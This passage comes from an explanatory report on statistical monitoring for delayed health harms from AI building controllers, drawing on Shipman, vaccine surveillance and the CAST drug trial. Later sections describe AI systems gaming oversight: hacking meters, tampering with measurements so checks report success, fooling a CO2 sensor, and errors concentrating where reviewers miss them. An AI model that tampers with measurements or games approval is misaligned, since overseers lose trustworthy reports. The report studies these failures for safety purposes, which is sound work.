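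| Place | The street where the crash happened | Often unclear, because people also spend time in other buildings |
| Reporting | Companies must report crashes to NHTSA | NHTSA's order does not apply, and medical records rarely mention the controller |
| Recording | Cameras, speed and whether the software was driving | Perhaps temperatures and fan settings, but seldom air quality and never the illness itself |
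| Exposure time | Miles, if the company publishes them | Home-years, which a vendor could count, though not how long people were at home |
| Base rate | Police records for the same city and type of road | Illness rates for a region, seldom for similar homes |

A vendor could fill some of these gaps by keeping logs and counting home-years, but this would not shorten the delay before a lung cancer appears or show what caused a particular heart attack. Homes do have one advantage over cars, which is that a vendor can randomly assign two versions of its software to similar homes, while Waymo has to compare its cars with other people's driving.

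## Continuous surveillance of deaths and side effects in medicine

If a company tests for harm only after collecting a fixed number of home-years, a dangerous controller keeps running until the study ends. Doctors and drug regulators face the same problem with deaths and side effects, so they use methods that let them check the figures as they arrive. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) traces these methods to quality control on armaments production lines in the Second World War.

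### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary 5% test gives a false alarm one time in twenty if someone looks at the data once. With repeated looks as data accumulate, the false alarm rate rises to about 19% for ten evenly spaced looks and 32% for fifty. The rate rises more slowly than the number of looks because each look includes all the earlier data.

The chance of a false alarm keeps rising because the test signals whenever the count is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the expected number. That gap, measured in standard deviations, fluctuates as cases come in and can eventually exceed 1.96 by chance. The James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* explains that the usual error formulas apply only to a single analysis. In the extreme case, someone who checks an ordinary test continuously is certain to get a false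 alarm eventually, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026).

### A score that anyone can check every day

A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score. Suppose a fleet of homes has x cases in a month when m were expected. If the controller is harmless, the Poisson distribution gives this count a probability of e^(−m) m^x / x!. If the controller multiplies the rate by R, the probability is e^(−Rm) (Rm)^x / x!. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the likelihood ratio, R^x e^(−m(R−1)), which measures how much better harm explains the count than chance does. Its logarithm is the amount to add to the score:

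x ln R − m(R − 1).

The test signals when the total reaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. At that point the data are 20 times as probable under the suspected harm as under no harm.

In an invented example, 12,000 homes have a base rate of 1 case per 1,000 home-years, so one case is expected each month. A test for a doubled rate (R = 2) adds 0.69 to its score for each case and subtracts 1 each month.

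| Month | Cases | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 3 | +1.08 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.39 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4 | +1.77 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.39 | 3.01 |

The test signals in month 6, after 13 cases instead of the expected 6.

A betting argument shows why frequent checking does not cause too many false alarms. A gambler starts with £1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio each month. If the controller is harmless, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. If more than one gambler in twenty could reach £20 and stop there, gamblers would end with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So if the controller is harmless, the chance of ever reaching £20 (a score of 3.0) is at most 5%, even if someone checks every day for ever.

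### How long a signal takes

If the true rate ratio is R, the score rises on average by R ln R − (R − 1) for each expected case. For a doubled rate that is 0.386, so the score reaches 3.0 after about 8 expected cases. For a rate ratio of 1.1 it is only 0.00484, and the signal takes about 620 expected cases, or 620,000 home-years at a base rate of 1 per 1,000. In a fleet of a million homes, a doubled rate would produce a signal in about three days and a 10% excess in about seven and a half months. (The true averages are slightly longer because the last case usually carries the score a little past 3.0.)

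The figure of 620,000 home-years is an average. By a rough calculation, half of the signals come before 470,000 home-years, and one in five comes after 900,000. A single one-sided test would have an 80% chance of detecting the same excess with about 640,000 home-years, so continuous checking needs about 40% more data for the same power. The extra data seems worthwhile because continuous checking can catch a much larger harm within days.

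The test can also stop early when the data favor no effect. In a lecture on *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Lauritzen (2004) lists three options after each observation: accept that there is no effect, reject that hypothesis, or collect more data. With a second stopping line below zero and a 20% chance of missing a 10% excess, the test would clear a harmless controller after about 290,000 home-years on average. This result would apply only to the software that ran during the test.

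The test also requires choosing R in advance, and a poor choice can make it useless. A score for a doubled rate rises only if the true rate ratio is above 1.44, so it would usually miss a 30% excess however long it ran. A score for a 10% excess would detect a doubling, but only after about 33 expected cases instead of 8. The simplest remedy is to split the gambler's £1 between the two bets and track the total. This combined test still has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and it signals after at most about 10 expected cases for a doubling and 760 for a 10% excess.

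### When the base rate is slightly wrong

These guarantees hold only if the company knows the base rate. If the true base rate is 3% higher than the company thinks, the chance that the test for a 10% excess ever flags a harmless controller rises from 5% to about 31%. If it is 5% higher, a false alarm is certain in the long run, because the score drifts upwards.

One remedy is to set a tolerated excess and test against that. If the company accepts any rate up to 1.05 times its estimated base rate, an error of up to 5% in that estimate no longer causes extra false alarms. But detecting a true rate ratio of 1.1 then takes about 2.6 million home-years on average.

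A comparison group solves the problem more easily if the homes are alike, because the score for each case then doesn't depend on the base rate. With two groups of equal size, each new case is equally likely to come from either group when the controller is harmless. If the controller multiplies the rate by R, the case comes from the AI group with probability R/(1 + R). A case in the AI group therefore adds ln(2R/(1 + R)) to the score, and a case in the other group adds ln(2/(1 + R)), which is negative.

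| True rate ratio | Average home-years to a signal, known base rate | Average home-years in each group, with a comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| 1.5 | 28,000 | 60,000 |
| 1.2 | 160,000 | 330,000 |
| 1.1 | 620,000 | 1.26 million |

The table assumes a base rate of 1 per 1,000 and a test designed for the true rate ratio. It also assumes independent cases, so an influenza outbreak in a few buildings could by itself raise the score above the threshold.

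### A chart that never falls below zero

The plain score works badly if a controller becomes harmful after years of safe operation. By then the score may be far below zero, and it has to climb back before it can signal. Hospitals therefore often use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which resets the score to zero whenever it would turn negative. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* explains that this reveals deterioration quickly, even after a run of good results. A building's controller might deteriorate after a software update.

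Resetting removes the 5% guarantee, because a chart that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm. With R = 2 and the line at 3.0, a harmless controller triggers the chart about once every 70 expected cases. In a fleet of a million homes with 1,000 cases a year, that is a false alarm every three or four weeks. Raising the line to 8 cuts this to about one every twelve years and delays detection of a doubled rate by only about five days.

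### Harold Shipman's patients

The best-known retrospective test of these charts concerns Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP) who murdered his patients. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and judged another 45 probable. Most were older women, many of whom died at home, and their deaths had looked natural. Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local GPs. Among people aged 65 or over, he estimated 175 excess deaths in women and 49 in men. Spiegelhalter and Best say this almost exactly matched the number of victims that age whom the inquiry later confirmed.

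According to Spiegelhalter and Best, a chart could in theory have signalled at the end of 1985, thirteen years before Shipman's arrest. By the end of 1985 he had killed more than 60 people. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared Shipman with. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into deaths at an English hospital, says that a chart starting in 1993 would have signalled about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

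Nobody could have drawn these charts at the time, because death rates for individual GPs were not available. Researchers at Imperial College London later assembled them by linking several national datasets, but only for 1993 onwards. Even adjusted for patients' ages, the rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs.

The Imperial team ran its charts on 1,009 GPs for 1993–99. The charts flagged twelve GPs at a strict threshold, including Shipman. The other eleven probably had high death rates because many of their patients lived in care homes. *Following Shipman* (2003) reports that the charts flagged 33 GPs at a lower threshold. The same proportions among the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would put about 290 innocent doctors under suspicion at the strict threshold and 860 at the lower one.

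The lower threshold had a calculated false alarm rate of 5%, yet it flagged 32 doctors besides the murderer. The calculation was meant to allow for unmeasured differences between patients, but it evidently did not capture all of them. Poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explain most of the additional alarms. More years of data would not have removed these alarms, because the doctors' patients really were dying at a higher rate. Similarly, an AI-controlled retirement complex could trigger an alarm because its residents are old.

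### What it took to clear five doctors

Five of the eleven GPs worked in West Sussex. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined the year in which each of the five had signalled. In those years, 257 of their patients died, about 110 more than expected for the patients' ages and sexes. Their patients' death rates were 1.45 to 2.39 times the county average, and tended to be higher for GPs with a larger share of deaths in nursing homes (correlation 0.95).

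Two experienced GPs then read the notes of 153 patients who had died. At least one of them would have signed the death certificate in 114 cases. The other 39 looked suspicious at first, because the patient's medical history pointed to the certified cause of death in only 23% of them, compared with 84% of the rest. But the notes for these 39 were much worse, and the investigators concluded that missing information explained the difference. Incomplete logs could similarly make an AI controller appear responsible for harm it didn't cause.

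Billett and colleagues found no evidence of poor care, but they admit that their inquiry was limited because the reviewers knew which doctors were under investigation and the study covered only one year for each. They also point out that blaming nursing homes does not show whether care in those homes was good. The work was slow and expensive even though it covered only five doctors.

English patients have registered with practices instead of individual GPs since 2004, which makes a GP who murders patients harder to detect because colleagues' patients dilute the excess deaths. In simulations based on Scottish practices, three years of CUSUM monitoring of all deaths detected an excess of ten deaths a year between 42% and 95% of the time. Counting only deaths outside hospitals and other institutions raised this to 85% or more. The CUSUM charts also flagged 15–28% of real practices.

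A company faces a similar choice about what to monitor. A chart for each software version will show a dangerous version sooner than a chart for each building, since every building has had many versions. But a chart for each building will show a dangerous, contaminated cooling tower sooner.

### A vaccine that doubled the risk of seizures

Vaccine programmes have used near-real-time monitoring with more success. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the CDC and several large health care organisations, checks vaccination and medical records every week. This showed an increase in seizures after a new combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In February 2008, the researchers warned the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, and the committee stopped preferring the combined vaccine to two separate injections.

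Nicola Klein and colleagues confirmed the finding in 2010 with about twice as much data. They compared 83,107 children aged 12 to 23 months who had received the combined vaccine with 376,354 who had received separate injections. Seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination were 1.98 times as common with the combined vaccine (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Fever causes these seizures, which are frightening but usually harmless.

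One extra case in 2,300 is too rare for a family doctor to notice. The monitoring could detect it because each dose had a date, the seizures followed within a known window, and the same organisations held records of both. Thousands of children of the same age had received the separate injections, which gave the researchers a good comparison group. A controller that changes the air in a home every five minutes has no single date of exposure, although the date of a major software update might serve as one.

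Even in this favourable setting, follow-up studies found that nine of the programme's first ten signals were spurious and only the seizure signal was real.

### Many outcomes and many buildings

False alarms become more common when a monitor covers many things at once. A company that tests 20 independent outcomes, each at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If it tests 1,000 buildings at the same level, it should expect 50 false alarms.

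The most cautious correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 buildings, this raises the line for the plain score from 3.0 to ln(1,000/0.05), or 9.9, and detecting a doubled rate then takes about 26 expected cases instead of 8. Monitoring 10 outcomes in each building raises the line only to 12.2, or 32 expected cases. The added delay is modest for a common illness, but an apartment block with 200 homes and a base rate of 1 per 1,000 expects just one case every five years. Detecting a doubling there would take about 40 years if it were the only block monitored and about 130 years if it were one of a thousand, so the company has to combine data across buildings to detect rare harms.

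Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 controllers are harmful, and a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting each one. The test would flag about 8 harmful controllers and 50 harmless ones, so roughly six alarms in seven would be wrong. A stricter threshold lowers that share but misses more harmful controllers. The right threshold depends on how much an investigation costs and how bad the harm is.

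Imperial College has long sent monthly alerts about deaths from particular diagnoses or procedures to the trusts that run English hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that chance alone could have triggered one alert in five, despite high thresholds.

The same study shows how easily a remedy can look effective when it follows an alert. The relative risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert and by 52% after six months. Most of the fall came before the researchers expected hospitals to have received the alert and made changes. Part of the explanation is regression to the mean. Alerts tend to come when deaths are unusually high by chance, so deaths tend to fall afterwards whatever the hospital does. Similarly, a company that restored its old software after a signal and saw illness decline could wrongly conclude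 that the change had worked.

### Investigation before blame

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* followed newborns with low scores on the Apgar test, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. In one year there were 27, ten more than expected. A plain score for a doubled rate would have reached only 1.7 over the whole year, but the charts signalled because they can pick out shorter periods with many cases. According to the study, a signal shows a change in the rate, and only an investigation, which should begin by checking the data, can find the cause.

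According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the regulator can write to a hospital trust and ask it to investigate, and a panel of clinicians and analysts then reviews the reply. *A practical method for monitoring general practice mortality in the UK* (Mohammed, Booth and colleagues, 2005) reports a pilot in Northern Ireland that aimed to use death rates to improve care as well as to watch for another Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using the charts for screening, then investigating cautiously in several stages.

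If illness appears to rise in an AI-controlled building, investigators could first look for duplicate records and changes in how hospitals code illnesses. They could then check whether the residents are unusually old or ill, and whether neighbouring buildings without the controller had a similar rise. If none of this explains the rise, they could check the controller's logs for changes in temperature or airflow before people fell ill.

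The company can restore an earlier version of the software before it knows whether the new one is causing harm. This usually only wastes some energy, whereas suspending a doctor because of a chart could ruin an innocent person's career. If the suspected harm is mild, the company could restore the old version in a randomly chosen half of the buildings. Comparing the two halves would then show whether the new version was responsible, because regression to the mean would affect both equally. If people may be dying, the company should restore the old version everywhere and investigate afterwards.

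### Monitoring AI systems after release

Medical AI could borrow these methods directly, but few products seem to have a plan for doing so. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and describes existing monitoring as manual and sporadic. Products without a published plan may still receive some monitoring.

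Dolin and colleagues propose testing separately for changes in the data a system receives and for changes in how well it performs. A heating controller trained in mild winters would receive different data in a severe one but might still perform well, so a change in the data should prompt a check of the outcomes before anyone declares a fault. The performance test sets off an alarm only when the decline exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. If performance has declined, the next step is to find which patients are affected. All this requires knowing the true outcomes, which are often late or missing, as the next section discusses.

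Zhou and colleagues extend the betting method to audits in which the auditor chooses what to examine next based on the results so far. Their test looks for any sizeable group of cases in which an AI system performs below a set standard. The auditor bets that the system falls below the standard in a suspected group, and the test rejects the system when the winnings reach 1 divided by the permitted false alarm rate, the same £20 threshold as before. Sometimes 20 observations were enough to reject a system. The test can be that fast when failures are frequent and easy to recognise, but detecting a 10% excess of a rare illness still requires hundreds of cases.

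An auditor of cooling towers could use the same freedom to sample the most suspicious buildings after each round of cultures. Finding nothing would be reassuring only if the auditor was good at choosing towers. Zhou and colleagues argue that, in AI audits generally, a weak auditor's failure to find a fault does not show that the system is sound.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address types of failure that nobody has seen yet. They start from an estimate by the statistician I. J. Good, who built on an idea of Alan Turing's. Good estimated the chance that the next observation is of a new kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 test runs produce three types of failure that each occurred only once, the chance of a new type on the next run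 is about 0.3%. Li and colleagues provide an upper limit on that chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing when the limit is low enough.

The method was tried on records of AI coding agents, whose failures a person or another program can label. It would suit faults such as a heater that switches off in freezing weather. It would not suit a slight rise in heart attacks, because then no single run of the controller contains a recognisable failure.

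*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) concludes that passing tests before deployment does not limit later harm from an AI system that acts in the physical world if its behaviour can change afterwards, so monitoring has to continue. Building controllers change routinely, through daily retraining and software updates.

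## Overseeing and retraining an AI when outcomes come late or never

A sequential test can signal within days, but only once cases reach the people counting them. Similarly, retraining corrects only mistakes that show up in the data. Some arguments about AI safety rely on this correction, so they are weaker when outcomes take decades to arrive.

### Mistakes small enough to correct later

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed first solving an easier version of the problem, which he calls the low-stakes setting. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of the AI's decisions matters much, so people care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but its developers keep retraining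 it on what happened, and it improves before its bad decisions do much harm in total. The main remaining difficulty is finding a good score to train it on.

A building controller seems to fit this description well, since one five-minute damper setting hardly affects anyone. But Christiano warns that even when stakes are low, things can get worse through thousands of small changes if people cannot understand what an AI is doing.

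He states the goal as a formula with three quantities:

- ρ is the most that a single decision can matter, meaning the largest difference in expected value between two possible choices, assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions.

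The system should do almost as well as an aligned one. Over T decisions, its total shortfall should be at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). If that multiple, ρ and k are all 1, the shortfall is at most 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and at most 1,000 after a million decisions, or 0.001 per decision. The average shortfall per decision approaches zero as T increases, even though the total can keep growing.

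The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining catches up. If that is large compared with everything at stake, the bound does not rule out a disaster. No decision can lose more than ρ, so T decisions can never lose more than ρT. With the multiple still at 1, the bound improves on this limit only when k√T is less than T, which means that T must exceed k².

BCOOLER, the cooling controller described earlier, made 288 decisions a day and its engineers retrained it daily, so k was about 288 for energy use. The bound becomes informative after 288² decisions, which take 288 days. If the feedback is an illness that appears after a month, k is about 8,760 and the bound takes 730 years to become informative. For an illness that appears after 25 years, it takes 66 million years.

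Those numbers are absurdly large partly because the formula is loose. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) derives a better guarantee by dividing the decisions among M copies of a learning algorithm. With a constant delay, M is one more than the delay, so each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. If one copy's shortfall without delay is at most √T, the total is at most M × √(T/M), which equals √(MT). The delay therefore multiplies the shortfall by √M instead of M, and the bound becomes informative after roughly the time one outcome takes to arrive. That reduces 730 years to a month and 66 million years to 25 years. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) improves such guarantees further without needing to know the longest delay in advance, though any algorithm must still wait for an outcome before learning from it.

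These proofs also require the problem to be convex, meaning the error has a single valley for the algorithm to descend into. Neural networks don't meet that condition, though Christiano expects them to behave similarly in practice.

He also concedes that nobody can compute the true value of every decision, because some decisions depend on facts that people will get no feedback about for years. He therefore lowers the goal to doing as well as an aligned system in expectation, given what people know at the time. That standard is reasonable for radon, because designers can include the estimated cancer risk in the score. But a controller could meet the standard and still make people ill through a hazard nobody has discovered.

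### A month or twenty-five years

Suppose a controller runs in a million homes that would normally have 1,000 cases of some illness a year, and it causes another 100 a year. It will cause about 8 extra cases before the first one is visible if outcomes arrive after a month, and 2,500 if they arrive after 25 years.

The company then needs time to distinguish the excess from chance. If the base rate is known, the sequential test described earlier needs about 620 expected cases on average to detect a 10% excess. That takes about seven and a half months in a million homes, and the controller causes another 62 cases in that time.

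| Outcome delay | Excess cases caused before the first one is visible | Excess cases caused by the time of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Fewer than 1 | 62 |
| One month | 8 | 70 |
| One year | 100 | 162 |
| 25 years | 2,500 | 2,562 |

When delays are short, most of the harm occurs while the company waits for enough data, so a test that needs fewer cases helps. But if the delay is 25 years, even a perfect test would prevent only 62 of the 2,562 cases. If every case takes exactly 25 years to appear, nearly all of the 2,562 people will fall ill after the company has corrected the software.

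A controller retrained daily would go through more than 9,000 rounds of training in those 25 years. If it is scored only on energy and comfort, each round could move it a little further in the harmful direction.

Even when the outcomes arrive, retraining the AI on them probably won't be enough. Controlling a million homes at five-minute intervals takes about 105 billion decisions a year, and no one could tell from 1,100 cases of illness which of those decisions to change. People would have to work out which setting was responsible and then change the score or the limits themselves.

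### Three ways to lose the feedback

Sometimes nobody records the harm. People with a mild infection stay at home, and doctors miss most cases of Legionnaires' disease. More testing would help, and approximate records might too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a system for monitoring medical imaging AI. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and clinicians inspect the cases where these differ from the imaging AI's predictions. The review warns that the extracted diagnoses may also be wrong.

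False positives can make a small excess of illness harder to detect. If software searches medical notes for an illness that affects 1 person in 1,000, and it wrongly flags another 1 in 1,000, the apparent base rate doubles. A real 10% excess then looks like 5%, and by the power formula used throughout, detecting it takes about twice as much exposure time.

In other cases a hospital records the illness but nobody connects it with the building. The record may contain a home address but not the office where the patient was exposed, or the patient may have moved since the exposure. Solving this problem requires linking medical records to lists of the buildings where people lived and worked, rather than better diagnosis.

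A controller may have been replaced by the time data on its effects arrive. Finding out in 2031 that a version from 2026 raised asthma by 10% is of little use unless the logs show what that version did differently. If they show that it halved the airflow overnight, engineers can check whether the current version does the same. A company could also keep an old version running in a random group of homes while it updates the others, so that the two versions can still be compared. It would have to install security fixes in the old version without changing how that version controls the equipment.

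### Watching the inputs in the meantime

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its recorded outcome the blind period. He lists seven kinds of proxy that developers can watch during this period. Some concern the model, such as changes in its inputs, outputs or confidence, or disagreement between several models. Others come from outside it, such as complaints, outcomes that arrive early, and approximate outcomes from other data.

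He tested the proxies for inputs, outputs and confidence on 590,540 online payments, using a simple model that predicts fraud. The first 30 days served as a reference, and he monitored the next five 30-day periods. When he added noise to some of the inputs, the combined proxies deviated from normal in all five periods. He then left the original inputs unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate in the last period was 0.2%. The proxies did not detect this change in any of the five periods.

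That failure was certain because all three proxies depend only on the inputs and the model, and he had changed neither. It is still a useful warning for buildings. If an owner lays a new floor that gives off a harmful vapour, the temperatures, airflows and carbon dioxide readings can all look normal while the same ventilation becomes less safe. Solozobov recommends checking real outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap the operator can tolerate, but this is impossible for a cancer that takes 25 years to appear. Early outcomes such as asthma attacks might show that the air has become worse, but he did not test such proxies, and the people who fall ill early may differ from those who fall ill later.

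Another approach is to look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulate the causes behind a dataset, then weaken one link at a time until a model's performance falls below an acceptable level. An engineer could use the same idea to estimate how much the link between carbon dioxide and infection could weaken before a ventilation controller stopped protecting people. However, the method assumes that there are no important unmeasured causes, such as an unsuspected vapour.

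Few monitoring tools have been tested under realistic conditions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

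If the outcome will arrive too late, experts can judge an action by the reasons for it. This is oversight by process instead of by outcome, and it can happen before anyone is exposed. For example, a water engineer can reject a plan to stop a hot-water pump for ten days without waiting for pneumonia cases, because the biology is clear enough.

Experts can't review 105,000 decisions a year in every building, so they would have to review general patterns of control, such as how often the software supplies the minimum amount of air. Software such as BCOOLER also provides no explanation for its decisions beyond a prediction of energy use and sensor readings. A language model could explain its choices, but oversight would then depend on whether the explanations that convince experts are correct.

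*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines AI agents that do alignment research. It argues that some of this research has no clear test of success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed, so reviewers' approval does not show that the work is correct. Training an agent to win approval then concentrates its errors among those that reviewers tend to miss.

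In an invented example, an AI writes plans containing 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors get through. If the developers train the AI to imitate the approved plans, 90 of its next 100 errors may be subtle. The reviewers would then miss 82 of those 100 errors, up from 50, even though they catch each kind of error at the same rate as before.

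Bowkis and colleagues note that most fields can tolerate errors of judgement because later experiments or real-world results expose them. They think alignment research can't rely on this, since a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. Mistakes about building controllers are usually less dangerous, but the results that expose them may come too late.

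One proposed remedy is to divide a difficult judgement into easier parts and check each one. According to the paper, some parts will still be difficult to judge, and the judgements are hard to combine when they share assumptions. Ten reports that a ventilation controller is safe would not be independent evidence if they all used the same estimate of the cancer risk from radon.

Expert review therefore seems most useful where the experts' knowledge has already been tested against outcomes, as with *Legionella* in warm water. It is much less useful for judging whether an unfamiliar airflow pattern might cause an illness that nobody has studied.

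### Rewarding what can be measured soon

Developers can also train a controller on early measurements, such as air quality, in place of the outcome. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that for many tasks, cheap measurements of concrete, short-term results would be enough to prevent most low-stakes failures of oversight. In its example, an AI running a power plant might buy electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters, but good measurements would soon reveal that the plant was producing nothing.

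The Redwood researchers acknowledge that their approach covers only consequences that appear soon, perhaps within a week, and that people can measure clearly at a reasonable cost. Much of what can go wrong in a building meets both conditions. Sensors can detect a freezing bedroom, a stopped fan or a lukewarm tank within hours, and a company that responded to all of them would probably prevent most of the serious failures. A slight rise in heart disease would appear too slowly and be too hard to measure for this approach to cover it.

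Rewarding software for a good reading also gives it a reason to improve the reading by any available means. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies AI systems that manipulate several measurements to create the appearance of success. It introduces four text datasets for testing ways to detect this. In one, short programs either leave a diamond in a vault or remove it, and some also alter the checks so that these still report a diamond. Several detection methods beat the simplest ones, but none was nearly as accurate as a detector trained on the true answers.

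A ventilation controller could do something similar without any intention to deceive. If blowing fresh air past the carbon dioxide sensor improves the score, training will favour it, even if people across the room get less air. Using several sensors makes this harder, because a low reading in one corner and a high one in another would look suspicious. But extra sensors do not help if the controller meets its target by taking air from rooms that have none.

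### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

Even an accurate measurement can mislead. People who have had a heart attack often have early extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as flecainide suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review, American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987.

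The trial enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six of these early beats an hour. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs. Heart monitors showed that the drugs suppressed the early beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or take a placebo. So the treatment had already worked, as judged by the proxy, for everyone in the comparison.

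| After an average of ten months | Flecainide or encainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The researchers stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Researchers kept studying the third drug, moricizine, until excess deaths ended that trial early too, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a page from the US heart institute (NHLBI).

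Other early warning signs would not have helped much. In the final data, the two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them, a difference too small to notice among people who were already seriously ill.

The trial could expose the failure because the harm was so large. Detecting a 2.5-fold risk when 3% of untreated patients die takes about 400 patients per group, according to the power formula. If the drugs had raised deaths by only 10%, the trial would have needed about 55,000 patients per group, and doctors might still be prescribing the drugs for this purpose.

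Although the early beats predicted death, suppressing them with these drugs would not necessarily prevent it. A treatment can improve a proxy while also affecting the patient in other ways. Carbon dioxide is a similar proxy for infection. A machine that chemically removed it from the air would improve the readings without removing any viruses. Radon is a safer proxy for the lung cancer it causes, because its radiation does the damage, but radon readings don't measure the controller's other effects on health.

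The trial is also relevant to expert review, because the argument for the drugs rested on a plausible account of how the heart works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* says that philosophers of medicine usually take the episode to show that statistics are better evidence than reasoning about mechanisms. It adds that Holman instead blames the influence of drug companies' money and thinks the episode is no reason to prefer statistics in general. If he is right, paying reviewers independently of the vendor may matter as much as the quality of their reasoning.

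The trial shows that a company should test at least some of its proxies against real outcomes before rewarding a controller for improving them. But one failure can't show how often proxies fail, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the trial's result too widely, to patients with heart conditions it never studied.

### Limiting the controller

Limits such as a minimum airflow, a minimum water temperature and a maximum number of homes restrict how much harm a mistake can do, even if nobody ever discovers it. In Christiano's terms, they reduce ρ when nobody can reduce k.

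Limiting the number of homes helps most when the delay is long. If the harmful controller runs in 50,000 homes instead of a million, it causes 5 excess cases a year, or 125 over a 25-year delay instead of 2,500. The test still requires about 620 expected cases, so the controller causes the same 62 excess cases while the company collects enough cases for the test, but over more than 12 years. For a harm that appears within a day, using fewer homes would therefore delay discovery without preventing many cases.

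Keeping the trial small may itself do harm, because the controller may be good for people. If it reduces the illness by 10%, keeping it out of the other 950,000 homes for 37 years would mean about 3,500 cases that it could have prevented, as well as lost energy savings. A company that does not know whether the controller increases or reduces illness cannot call the small trial the safe choice without weighing both possibilities.

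Limits on the settings avoid some of that drawback, but they require knowing which settings are dangerous. A controller can also do harm while staying within every limit, by running at the minimum airflow all winter when the old controller did so only on the coldest days. Engineers could reduce this risk by limiting the average as well as the extremes, and by keeping both within the range that similar buildings have used for decades. That range isn't necessarily healthy, but people have lived with it long enough that large harms could have appeared.

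Such limits should be measured from a fixed baseline. If each update may instead reduce average airflow by 2% from the previous version, every change looks trivial, but 20 such reductions leave the building with about a third less fresh air.

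## Reporting and liability rules for harm without a visible incident

Companies choose their own limits on a controller unless a law requires them to look for harm, report it or pay for it. Two European Union laws could impose such duties. The AI Act regulates AI systems and applies its strictest rules to those it classes as high-risk, while the Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products. Both work best when an identifiable person is injured and the cause can be traced. If a controller makes a common illness 10% more frequent, nobody can tell which patients it harmed, so there may be no incident report and no successful claim.

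### Which building systems count as high-risk

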